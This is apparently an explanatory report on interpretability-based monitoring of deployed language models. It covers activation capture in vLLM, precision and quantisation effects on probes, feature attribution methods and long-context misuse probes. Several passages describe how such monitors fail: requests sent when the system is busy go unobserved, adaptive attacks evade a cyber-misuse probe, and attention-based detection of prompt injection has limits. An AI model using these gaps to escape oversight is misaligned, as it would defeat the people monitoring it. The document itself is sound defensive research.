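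DMI-Lib is still limited by data transfer. With all 325 capture points on and only prefill running, which produces activations fastest, the overhead rose to between 575% and 726%. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. The operator then has to either slow the model or leave some requests unobserved. In one test, leaving requests unobserved cut the overhead from 692% to 56%. Missing requests may not matter in a research dataset, but they weaken a security monitor because an attacker might be able to escape observation by sending a request when the system is busy.

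Attention scores also cannot be read under fused kernels. Capturing the queries and keys (the lists of numbers from which attention computes its scores) is possible, but it slightly changed the output of one of the models at 16-bit precision. The capture point prevented the compiler from merging neighbouring steps, which altered the rounding.

vLLM Hook, IBM's open-source plug-in, takes another route to the attention scores. It saves the queries and keys of a few chosen heads and recomputes the scores from them afterwards. One of its applications looks for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. The plug-in measures how much attention certain heads pay to the developer's original instruction, and a low score suggests that something else in the prompt has displaced it. The bank could run such a check on documents that customers upload.

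In tests by Yu and colleagues, vLLM Hook was far too slow for a product. Even at one request per second, replies took 10 to 15 times as long to start as in plain vLLM, and each token took 5 to 8 times as long. Those results are for the first version, from March 2026, which copied data synchronously and prevented the use of CUDA graphs. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang et al., 2026) describes a redesign from November that builds the capture operation into the graphs by default. The paper calls the remaining decode overhead "small" but gives no figures, so it is not yet clear how the new version compares with DMI-Lib.

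vLLM itself has been able to export activations since version 0.18. Its developers built the feature for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large model checks them. Training a draft model often requires the large model's activations. As Schmitt-Ulms explains, the feature adds a dummy draft model that does no drafting and simply puts the activations it receives into its own KV cache. vLLM can then manage them with the memory system it already has.

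The feature saves activations for prompt tokens only, and its first version blocks other work while writing to disk. The example in vLLM's documentation also turns off chunked prefill. *Beyond Hidden States*, from ProjectDMX, the group behind DMI-Lib, reports that DMI-Lib captures about 13 times as much data per token from one model. The extra data helps research into how the model computes its answers, but a bank that wants to run one probe on incoming messages needs only one of the captured tensors.

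Besides capturing activations quickly, the engine has to match each score to its request and hold the text back until the check has finished, or a harmful reply can still reach the user. Zhang and colleagues' system does both inside vLLM, and detects when an optimisation has skipped the capture. Each time the capture runs, it writes the current step number next to the activations. If that number does not match the one the engine expects, the user gets a fixed refusal. When the team removed the capture operation from 384 requests after startup, the system refused all of them.

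With vLLM's default optimisations on, the system kept at least 96% of normal throughput, compared with 17 to 85% for the alternative designs tested. However, customers would notice a delay that throughput does not measure, because the system holds back the whole reply until the model has finished it. The system also does not support speculative decoding or tensor parallelism, so it cannot run any model that needs tensor parallelism to work across several GPUs. It does not start in unsupported configurations, so operators find out about the problem before customers do.

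### Differences in numerical precision

Even when the engine delivers the right activations, they may differ from those the researchers used to train the probe or SAE. One reason is that computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of requests in the batch. The same customer message can therefore produce slightly different activations when the bank is handling more requests.

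*Same Probe, Different Numbers* tested the effect on 768 probes across three models, several batch sizes and three 16- or 32-bit number formats. Only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts changed on prompts, but 2.8% changed in decode, mainly because rounding had changed the text. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model writes, and everything after it may differ. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size changed the token at position 20 in a quarter of the replies. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of the probes' verdicts changed, compared with at most 0.15% where it had not.

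The probes classified the sentiment of short reviews and detected spam, which may be easier than detecting a well-disguised attack. The result still matters for investigating alerts, because if the bank reran a suspicious conversation to check an alert about the model's reply, it could get a different reply and a different verdict. The bank should therefore store the original text and score. vLLM also has a mode that makes results independent of the batch, but it is slower and does not work with every model.

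Quantisation changes the numbers much more. It stores each weight in a small number of bits, such as 8 or 4, which saves memory and can speed up serving. Companies usually accept a quantised model if its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) or its test scores stay close to the original's. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) examines whether SAE features also survive. Duan ran the same text through the original and quantised versions of two small models, applied the same SAE to both versions, and counted a feature as surviving if its strengths in the two versions correlated above 0.9.

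| Bits per weight | Features surviving, Pythia-70M | Features surviving, Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 99% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86% | 81% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62% | 51% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38% | 28% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 15% | 12% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text better than before even though nearly a fifth of its active features no longer met the threshold. A company that checked only perplexity would have missed the damage. Features that never became very strong were most at risk, because rounding errors can more easily swamp a weak signal.

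The 4-bit figures are probably too pessimistic for commercial models. Duan simulated the simplest kind of rounding, whereas methods such as GPTQ and AWQ choose the rounded values more carefully. Few companies would deploy a model whose perplexity had risen by 46%. The survival rate also depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the rate for Pythia at 6 bits from 62% to 80%. The 8-bit results are encouraging, although both models are far smaller than most commercial ones.

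Other studies have found milder effects. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports no major change in models' confidence or in the number of neurons that never activate, though the effects varied with the context. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found that quantisation reduced the quality of models' explanations of their own answers by at most 4.4%, a decline that another language model did not fully detect when judging the explanations. These studies provide little evidence on whether an existing probe would still work, since a model can have the same number of inactive neurons and still represent a particular property differently.

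*DECK* (2026), a study of false statements by language models, compared the last-layer activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 16 bits with those from a 4-bit version. The average cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was 0.98 out of 1. For two lists of equal length, that means a difference of √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2, or 20% of their length. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changing the batch size in bfloat16 moved activations by only about 1%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and layers, but it suggests that findings about bfloat16 rounding do not carry over to 4-bit weights.

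A probe fitted to the 16-bit activations performed about as well as one fitted to the 4-bit activations. The 4-bit activations therefore still contained the information, but this does not show that a probe the bank trained on one version would work on the other. A shift in activations changes a linear probe's output only to the extent that the shift lies along the probe's direction, and the average similarity does not measure how much of it does.

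The bank can avoid the question by fitting its probe to the quantised model it serves. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) did this with three 4-bit models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and found that linear probes could separate true from false statements in the middle and later layers. To refit a probe, the bank runs the labelled examples through the served model again, which it may also have to do after a model update. Refitting an SAE requires collecting new activations from millions or billions of tokens.

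## Feature attribution: model calls, gradients and artificial inputs

Feature attribution avoids many of the problems of reading activations, because most attribution methods need only a model's inputs and outputs. But they must run the model many times to explain one output, often on altered inputs that no customer would send. The repeated runs take a lot of compute for language models, and the altered inputs can make the results misleading for any model.

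### How the methods divide credit

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the features of an input, such as the columns of a loan application. Suppose a bank's credit model gives an average score of 600 but gives 572 to an applicant with missed payments and a long employment record. If the model receives the missed payments first, the score falls to 560, and the employment record then raises it to 572. If it receives the employment record first, the score rises to 610, and the missed payments then lower it to 572. Depending on the order, the missed payments lower the score by 40 or 38 points, and the employment record raises it by 12 or 10. The Shapley value is a feature's average effect over all orders, which is −39 for the missed payments and +11 for the employment record. These add up to −28,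 the difference between the applicant's score and the average.

For n features, the credit of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the features other than i. Here, v(S) is the model's output given only the features in S, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

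*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and showed that it is the only additive attribution method with three properties Lundberg and Lee considered desirable. The attributions plus a constant baseline must sum to the model's output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof leaves open how to calculate v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are known. A credit-scoring model expects a number in every column, so the software has to fill in values for the features outside S.

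KernelSHAP, the version that works with any model, fills those columns with values from other applicants' records and averages the model's outputs. It does this for a sample of subsets, then fits a linear formula with one coefficient per feature. A subset of s features gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where n is the total number of features and C(n, s) is the number of subsets of size s. With 20 features, a subset of one feature counts nearly 50,000 times as much as a subset of ten. With these weights, the coefficients equal the Shapley values if KernelSHAP runs every subset, and approximate them if it runs only some.

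LIME uses different weights, which favour altered inputs close to the original. Lundberg and Lee objected that these weights were chosen by rule of thumb, so LIME's credits may not add up to the output.

Integrated gradients takes a different approach. The user picks a baseline input x′, and the method adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

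Suppose each of the first three missed payments lowers an applicant's score by 20 points, and further ones have no effect. For an applicant with six missed payments, the gradient is zero, because one more or one fewer would not change the score. A method that used only that gradient would attribute nothing to missed payments. Along the line from zero missed payments to six, the slope is −20 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is −10. Multiplying that by 6 gives the correct loss of 60 points. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over a fixed number of steps, such as 50.

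### The cost of repeated runs

A model with 20 features has 2^20 feature subsets, or about 1.05 million. If the software fills the missing columns from 100 other applicants' records, an exact calculation takes about 105 million model runs for one explanation. Sampling takes far fewer runs, few enough to be manageable for a small credit model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) found that KernelSHAP's results settled after about 3,000 samples on a dataset of German loan applicants with 20 features.

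Repeated runs are much less manageable for a language model, which has to process a prompt each time. Explaining one reply by sampling 2,000 subsets of its prompt takes about 2,000 further runs, which could use as much computing as answering 2,000 customers. It takes less computing if the serving engine can report the probability of the original reply, because the model then does not have to write a new reply for each subset.

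*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives affected the answers of five language models. With 200 sampled subsets for each of 285 questions, the main experiment took 57,000 calls per model, and follow-up experiments brought the total to about 1.4 million. The paper presents this as work done only once per model. The study also needed only a few samples per question because it was looking for large effects across many questions, whereas a bank explaining one reply has only that reply to work with.

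A simple program calls the model on the same subsets again for each feature. *llmSHAP* (2025) avoids this by storing every result, which cuts the number of calls for ten features from 10,240 to 1,024. The paper also describes a sliding window that calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring features at a time while leaving the rest of the prompt in place. With 100 sentences and a window of five, this method needs at most 3,072 calls. But it could miss an interaction between distant sentences, such as a rule at the start of the lending policy and an exception at the end.

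Prefix caching also helps if the altered text comes last. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) puts the unchanged question first for this reason and varies only what follows. If the bank deletes a sentence near the start of a prompt, the engine must reprocess everything after it.

Integrated gradients with 50 steps needs only 50 forward passes through the model, but it also needs 50 backward passes, which calculate gradients by working from the output back to the input. Serving engines do not normally provide backward passes. A backward pass uses intermediate results from every layer, which an engine discards to leave room for the KV cache. A bank that hosts an open-weight model would have to load another copy in a library such as PyTorch, and a bank that rents a closed model cannot use the method. Fifty steps may be too few. Krishna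 and colleagues used 500 for a small news classifier and 1,500 for tabular data, although they deliberately chose high numbers.

### Why tree models are the exception

Shapley values take little computation for the regression formulas and decision trees used in credit and fraud scoring. In a linear formula with independent features, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. If each year of employment adds 4 points, and an applicant has 8 years against an average of 5, the Shapley value for employment is 12 points.

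A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the applicant has missed more than two payments, until it reaches a leaf that holds a score. Commercial models often add up the scores of hundreds of trees. A feature's Shapley value for the whole model is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees, so software can calculate them one tree at a time.

TreeSHAP, an algorithm for tree-based models, uses the tree's structure to avoid sampling. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, explain that it works from the share of training records in each leaf. When the tree splits on a missing feature, the algorithm can follow both branches and weight them by these shares, so it does not have to invent a value for the feature.

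The number of subsets also stops being a problem. A path with six questions involves at most six features, so its leaf has at most 2^6 = 64 relevant subsets, no matter how many columns the application has. TreeSHAP does not have to go through these one at a time. A lender can therefore calculate attributions for every decision, whether to give refused applicants reasons or to help an analyst review a suspicious payment.

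### Inputs that never occur

A fast calculation can still give a misleading answer if features are correlated. An example based on one in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows why. A model has two inputs, x1 and x2, and returns x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both average 0. The case to explain is (1, 1), for which the model returns 1.

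| Features the model knows | Output if missing features are replaced independently | Output if the correlation is respected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the software replaces each feature independently, x1 adds 1 in either order and x2 adds nothing, so x1 gets a credit of 1 and x2 gets 0. If the software preserves the correlation, knowing x2 also reveals x1, so whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 0.5.

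Independent replacement shows which inputs the model's formula uses, while the other version, often called conditional, shows which inputs carry information about the output. Both are correct here, because someone who knows x2 can predict the model's output exactly, but changing x2 alone would not change that output.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between independent and conditional replacement depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the ranking from independent replacement. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear formula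 that ranking directly measures how much the output changes when a feature is set to its average. But the test does show that the conditional version can direct a refused applicant to features that the model ignores.

The conditional version did better in a study of gene activity in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. Researchers in such a case want to find every gene that carries information, including those the model did not use. Similarly, a bank that had removed age from its credit model might want to know whether other columns still revealed it.

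Independent replacement, however, runs the model on inputs that never occur. To find the output when only x1 is known, the software keeps x1 = 1 and draws x2 from the whole population. It may therefore run the model on (1, −1), although x2 always equals x1. With real loan applications, it could create a 22-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment.

The first model ignores x2, so these impossible inputs do no harm. But suppose training had instead produced a model that returns 11·x1 − 10·x2. The two models give the same output for every real case, since x1 and x2 are always equal, so the bank's records couldn't distinguish them. Independent replacement gives credits of 11 and −10 for the second model, while the conditional version still gives 0.5 and 0.5. Kumar and colleagues object that a model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data affects the explanation, even though the model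 has learned little about such inputs.

Janzing and colleagues would reply that the second model does use x2, and that an explanation of the model should report this. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and used independent replacement as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent replacement is the right definition. Their argument is convincing when the question is what would happen if someone changed a number in the application, but less so when the bank wants to know what distinguishes its real customers.

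Kumar and colleagues also cite 2020 work by Slack and colleagues showing that a model's owner can mislead explainers that rely on artificial inputs.

### Disagreement between methods

Krishna and colleagues studied how often attribution methods contradict one another in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. The interviewees were concerned when methods chose different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but they did not much mind differences in the numbers, because LIME and SHAP measure different things. One interviewee described a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

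The team then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods, including integrated gradients. They used the German loan data, a table of seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, a collection of news articles and a set of photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, perhaps because it had more features to rank.

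The methods agreed even less on text. The team compared the 11 words each method ranked as most important, and in most comparisons fewer than 10% held the same position in both lists. This test is strict, since two words of nearly equal importance can easily swap places. But the correlation between complete rankings was also low, at about 0.2 to 0.4 between KernelSHAP and the other methods.

The results for photographs suggest that agreement between attribution methods depends heavily on the choice of features. LIME and KernelSHAP rankings of large regions in each photograph had a correlation of 0.90. At the level of single pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and another gradient method was 0.001.

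In a separate survey, 25 people, about half of them from universities, were shown pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. Their reasons were often general, such as the theory behind a method or how recent its paper was, and about a third of the time they preferred the explanation that matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky for a bank checking whether its model is doing something unexpected.

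Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of practitioners either resolved disagreements with personal rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them. The figure comes from only 14 people, so it is a weak estimate of how common the problem is. The interviews are better evidence that the problem exists, though they also cover a small group.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while a Shapley value compares the case with an average, and a model can respond differently to each. But a customer who receives only one explanation will not know that another method would have given a different main reason.

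### Tests on language models

Researchers usually test an attribution for text by deleting the words or sentences it ranks highest and observing how much the output changes. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applied several methods, including a version of LIME, to generated biographies and found that this test is limited because a model can write plausible text without the relevant sentences, using what it learned in training. The bank's assistant might likewise repeat a common lending rule after the bank deletes it from the prompt, and the bank could then wrongly conclude that the assistant had not read the rule.

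Longer replies add another difficulty, because each word a model writes also influences the words that follow. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) accounts for these intermediate effects instead of linking each output word directly to the prompt. On two question sets, with two models of 8 billion parameters, its method did better than the standard approach in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The average gain on mathematics problems was 16%. These comparisons do not show how close either method comes to the model's actual computation. The tests also altered the prompts, so they share the problem of artificial inputs.

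SHAP does not necessarily work better on a model's internal features than on its input words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied it to 116 SAE features and compared the score each feature received with the effect of turning that feature up or down. The scores correlated only weakly with the size of the effect (about 0.26 to 0.28) and not significantly with its direction. SHAP could therefore help a researcher decide which features to examine first, but not predict whether strengthening one would raise or lower the output.

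*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) found integrated gradients more stable than SHAP in a small comparison on a sentiment classifier. Kancharla judged the results mainly by eye, on short sentences, so they are weak evidence about a chatbot's long replies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that verdicts on faithfulness can vary across tasks and models, and calls their validation an open problem. A bank therefore cannot assume that a method that did well on a published benchmark will do well on its own prompts.

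Ordinary language models have no natural way to represent a missing word. Zeros, random words and the halfway points that integrated gradients uses may all be unlike anything the model saw in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Guide Labs that learned to handle missing words because its training regularly replaced words with a special marker. This removes one source of artificial inputs, but only for companies willing to use such a model.

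### What defenders recommend

Defenders of attribution accept many of these criticisms and call for more careful use. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method depends on assumptions, so it often makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions.

One remedy is for the bank to compare each refused applicant with a fixed baseline, a typical approved applicant, instead of a shifting sample of other people. The explanation then has a clear meaning, and each subset needs only one model run. But the software still mixes the two applicants' details and can run the model on impossible combinations, such as (1, 0) in the earlier example if the baseline is (0, 0).

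Conditional versions avoid impossible combinations, but the software has to estimate how the features depend on one another. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) argues that having two versions is not a flaw peculiar to Shapley values, because any method has to decide how correlated features share credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the conditional result also depends on which features the analyst includes. In the example, leaving out x2 raises the credit for x1 from 0.5 to 1, although the model has not changed. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes dividing credit according to known causes, but the bank would have to know, for instance, how far a job loss caused the missed payments.

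A bank can also check stability by repeating an explanation with new samples or slightly different inputs. This reveals explanations that depend on chance, but it will not make different methods agree. Krishna and colleagues used enough samples that adding more barely changed the results, and the methods still disagreed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the harder test of running the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights. If the explanation looks much the same, it does not reflect anything the model learned.

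*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) goes further and trains models so that different explainers agree about them more often. This would spare the bank some choices between conflicting explanations, although two explainers can agree and both be wrong.

The most practical advice for language models is to use a few meaningful features instead of hundreds of words. *Shapley in Context* (2026) scores the risks that companies disclose in their annual reports and treats each risk heading as one feature. An average report has five headings, so exact Shapley values require only 2^5 = 32 subsets. The bank could similarly divide its assistant's prompt into the customer's file, the credit model's output, the lending policy, the earlier conversation and the latest message. Removing a whole document is also less artificial than removing scattered words, since some real requests arrive without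 one.

Thirty-two runs are too many for every reply but practical for investigating a complaint. If the assistant told a customer that low income caused the refusal, the bank could check which of the five parts of the input made that sentence more likely. This would not identify the exact words responsible, but the bank could repeat the analysis within the part that had the largest effect.

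## Probes trained on test data and run on live traffic

A probe takes far less computing than feature attribution, but engineers must first train it on labelled examples, which may look quite different from what customers send. The bank's engineers might write a few hundred account-takeover attempts, add ordinary questions from a public collection, and set some of the examples aside for testing. Customers then paste in whole contracts, switch between languages and make typing mistakes. A probe can be almost perfect in testing and still do badly when live data differ from the training data, which researchers call a distribution shift.

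### How long inputs defeat an average

The mean linear probe averages the token scores w·x over the whole prompt. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores +10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is (50 × 10 − 450) / 500 = +0.1, so the probe catches the request. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request gives an average of about −1, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, so the probe misses it.

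An attention probe uses a weighted average, so that some tokens can count for more than others:

f(attention) = Σⱼ aⱼ · (v·yⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·yₖ)

Here yⱼ stands for the activations at token j after a small neural network has transformed them. Training sets q, which determines the weights, and v, which determines the scores. A probe can add up the results of several such calculations, called heads. The weighting has a limited effect because the weights in each head must add up to 1. If each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of each harmless one, the harmful passage gets 94% of the weight in the 500-token prompt but less than 1% in the 900,000-token prompt, where the score is still about −0.9.

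Taking a maximum avoids this dilution. The probe can average the scores within every window of, say, ten consecutive tokens and keep the highest average. A window inside the harmful passage averages +10 however long the rest of the prompt is. But every window is also another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless window sets off the probe with probability p, and the windows are independent, the chance that at least one of m windows does so is

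1 − (1 − p)^m

If a probe has a one-in-a-million chance of falsely flagging each window of text, and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is about 0.05% for 500 windows and 59% for 900,000. Real windows overlap and neighbouring text tends to be similar, so the true figure for a long prompt would probably be lower. It would still rise with length, so a threshold that works for short messages could flag a large share of long documents.

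Evidence from another task, detecting false statements in a model's replies, supports using a maximum. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad example a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On one model, when the length limit was raised, the average reply grew from 237 to 922 tokens and the maximum's lead over the mean grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points (hundredths of AUC). However, AUC does not depend on a threshold, so these figures do not show how many false alarms a product would produce.

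### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues ran into the length problem when they built probes to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts prompts of about a million tokens. These requests are difficult to identify because defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers, such as how a well-known breach happened or whether a piece of code has a weakness. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attack requests and the harmless questions that resemble them.

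The training set was small, with 3,175 examples, of which only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The team used a separate validation set to choose thresholds, and made the test data differ from both on purpose:

| Type of input | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless requests | From one Google product | From another product, no coding | From that other product, coding only |
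| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conversations of several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks designed to evade safeguards | No | No | Yes |

The team made the harmless long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, by combining ordinary coding requests with public code repositories. They made the long attacks in a similar way from harmful requests. Many of those requests also appeared among the short training examples, so the team excluded the attacks built from them, which left 436 of 2,147.

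They designed two probes for long prompts. MultiMax takes the highest-scoring token for each head h and adds up the results:

f(MultiMax) = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

The other design computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

f(rolling) = maxₜ [ Σ aⱼ·(v·yⱼ) / Σ aⱼ ], with both sums over the ten tokens ending at t

It is a compromise between an average and a maximum, and a single odd token is less likely to trigger it than to trigger MultiMax.

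The result of training a probe depends on the random numbers it starts from. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 different starting points (seeds) and kept the version with the lowest validation error. The choice of seed mattered much less than the choice of design. Picking the best seed instead of a typical one lowered the test error by a median of 0.003, while the gap between the mean linear probe and the best design was 0.039. The seed that performed best on the test data was often much better than the one they picked, presumably because the validation data contained no long prompts and few of the other difficult cases.

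| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short requests flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Plain attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
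| Rolling-window attention probe (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The mean linear probe and the plain attention probe caught most short attacks but almost no long ones. Their false positive rates on long prompts were low only because they hardly ever flagged a long prompt of any kind. The designs based on a maximum instead flagged too many long prompts. MultiMax with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, much as the window calculation above would suggest. Its threshold was set on short prompts, and in a long prompt each of its 20 maxima covered hundreds of thousands of extra tokens, any of which could produce a high score.

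The selected probe avoided both failures on long prompts. It was weaker on conversations, where it missed 26% of attacks, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also flagged 11% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. That figure is imprecise because the test apparently had only 61 conversations (its published rates are all multiples of 1/61). The error bars on the overall results were also wide, and the differences between the best few designs were not statistically significant.

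Training on long prompts also works, as the table shows, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for the long prompts did not fit in the memory of the team's accelerators (specialised chips similar to GPUs), so the software had to keep moving data in and out during training. The extra cost matters most for a team that wants to try many designs. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve produced variants of MultiMax without being given that design. Its final probe missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts. These results are weaker evidence that the probe generalises from short prompts than they seem, because the scores that guided the search included some from long prompts.

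A company whose inputs are all short may not need a new design. On a set of public classification tasks where the training and test data were alike, the plain attention probe did as well as any other. It can also run during decode without rereading the earlier tokens. For each head, the software keeps the current average A and the total weight so far, and updates the average with each new token's score s:

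A(new) = A + β · (s − A)

where β is the new token's share of the total weight. The study itself tested only inputs, so it does not show how well any of these probes would detect harm in a reply as the model writes it.

The study is also limited to cyber misuse, apart from the public classification tasks. Its long prompts were synthetic, and a request attached to several code repositories is probably easier to separate from its surroundings than one that develops over a long working session. Adaptive attacks, which people adjust in response to a defence, remained largely unsolved. On a set of attacks designed to evade detection, the selected probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, using the language model only where the probe's result was uncertain. They give no detection rates from live traffic.

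### Synthetic training data at Rakuten

Google could use real traffic for its harmless examples after removing personal details, but this does not work for a probe meant to detect those details, because it has to learn from them. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes such a case. Rakuten wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of messages to its AI agents before processing them further. It did not want to train on its users' real data, so Goodfire trained the probes on synthetic messages, without access to Rakuten's production data. The companies then tested the probes on real messages in English and Japanese.

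The probes use activations from a sidecar model, Llama 3.1 8B, which processes each message in sections of up to 128 tokens that overlap by 32. A classifier labels every token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none. The short sections help with the length problem because no input is much longer than those the probe was trained on. Goodfire tried ordinary probes, attention probes and SAE probes, which first pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder and then classify the resulting features.

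The probes were tested on three sets of messages. The first contained synthetic messages like those in training, and the second added synthetic messages that imitated the format of real ones and the mix of personal data in them. The third contained real messages, which were more varied in format and length. SAE probes found a larger share of the personal data than the other probes did, and lost less accuracy between synthetic and real messages. The share found was the main criterion, because the error Rakuten most wanted to avoid was missing a customer's address.

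Goodfire also asked the same Llama model to find the personal data through an ordinary prompt. It compared the results by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged items that really are personal data) and recall R (the share of personal data found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The SAE probe scored 96% and the prompted model 51%. The activations evidently contained information that the prompt did not elicit. But only the probe had been trained for the task, so training may explain part of the gap. Two larger models, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, did about as well as the probe when prompted, but cost roughly 10 and 500 times as much.

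A fairer comparison is with DeBERTa, a small language model that Goodfire fine-tuned on the same task. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe when an answer had to mark the exact boundaries of an item, and beat it when covering half of the item was enough. If the bank only wanted to detect personal data, it might do better with a fine-tuned model of this kind. Goodfire argues that a company already running a sidecar can add more probes with little extra compute. Adding a probe for account takeovers, for example, would leave the existing probe unchanged, whereas further fine-tuning of a single model could make it worse at its old task.

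Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, which Goodfire calls the first known use of SAEs in a company's safeguards for language models. The study was written by people from Goodfire, the vendor, and Rakuten, its customer, so it is not independent. It is still useful evidence because it includes tests on real messages and reports a baseline that did better than Goodfire's own method. Training on synthetic data solves only part of the privacy problem, because someone still has to label the addresses in a sample of real messages to find out how many a probe misses.

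### Why SAE probes won here and lost elsewhere

The result surprised Goodfire because SAE probes had mostly done worse than probes on raw activations in earlier tests. According to Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), they did worse in 98% of the settings in a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, which covered 113 tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also reported disappointing results. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) repeated part of the 2025 comparison on eight text-classification datasets, and both kinds of probe scored 92.21%.

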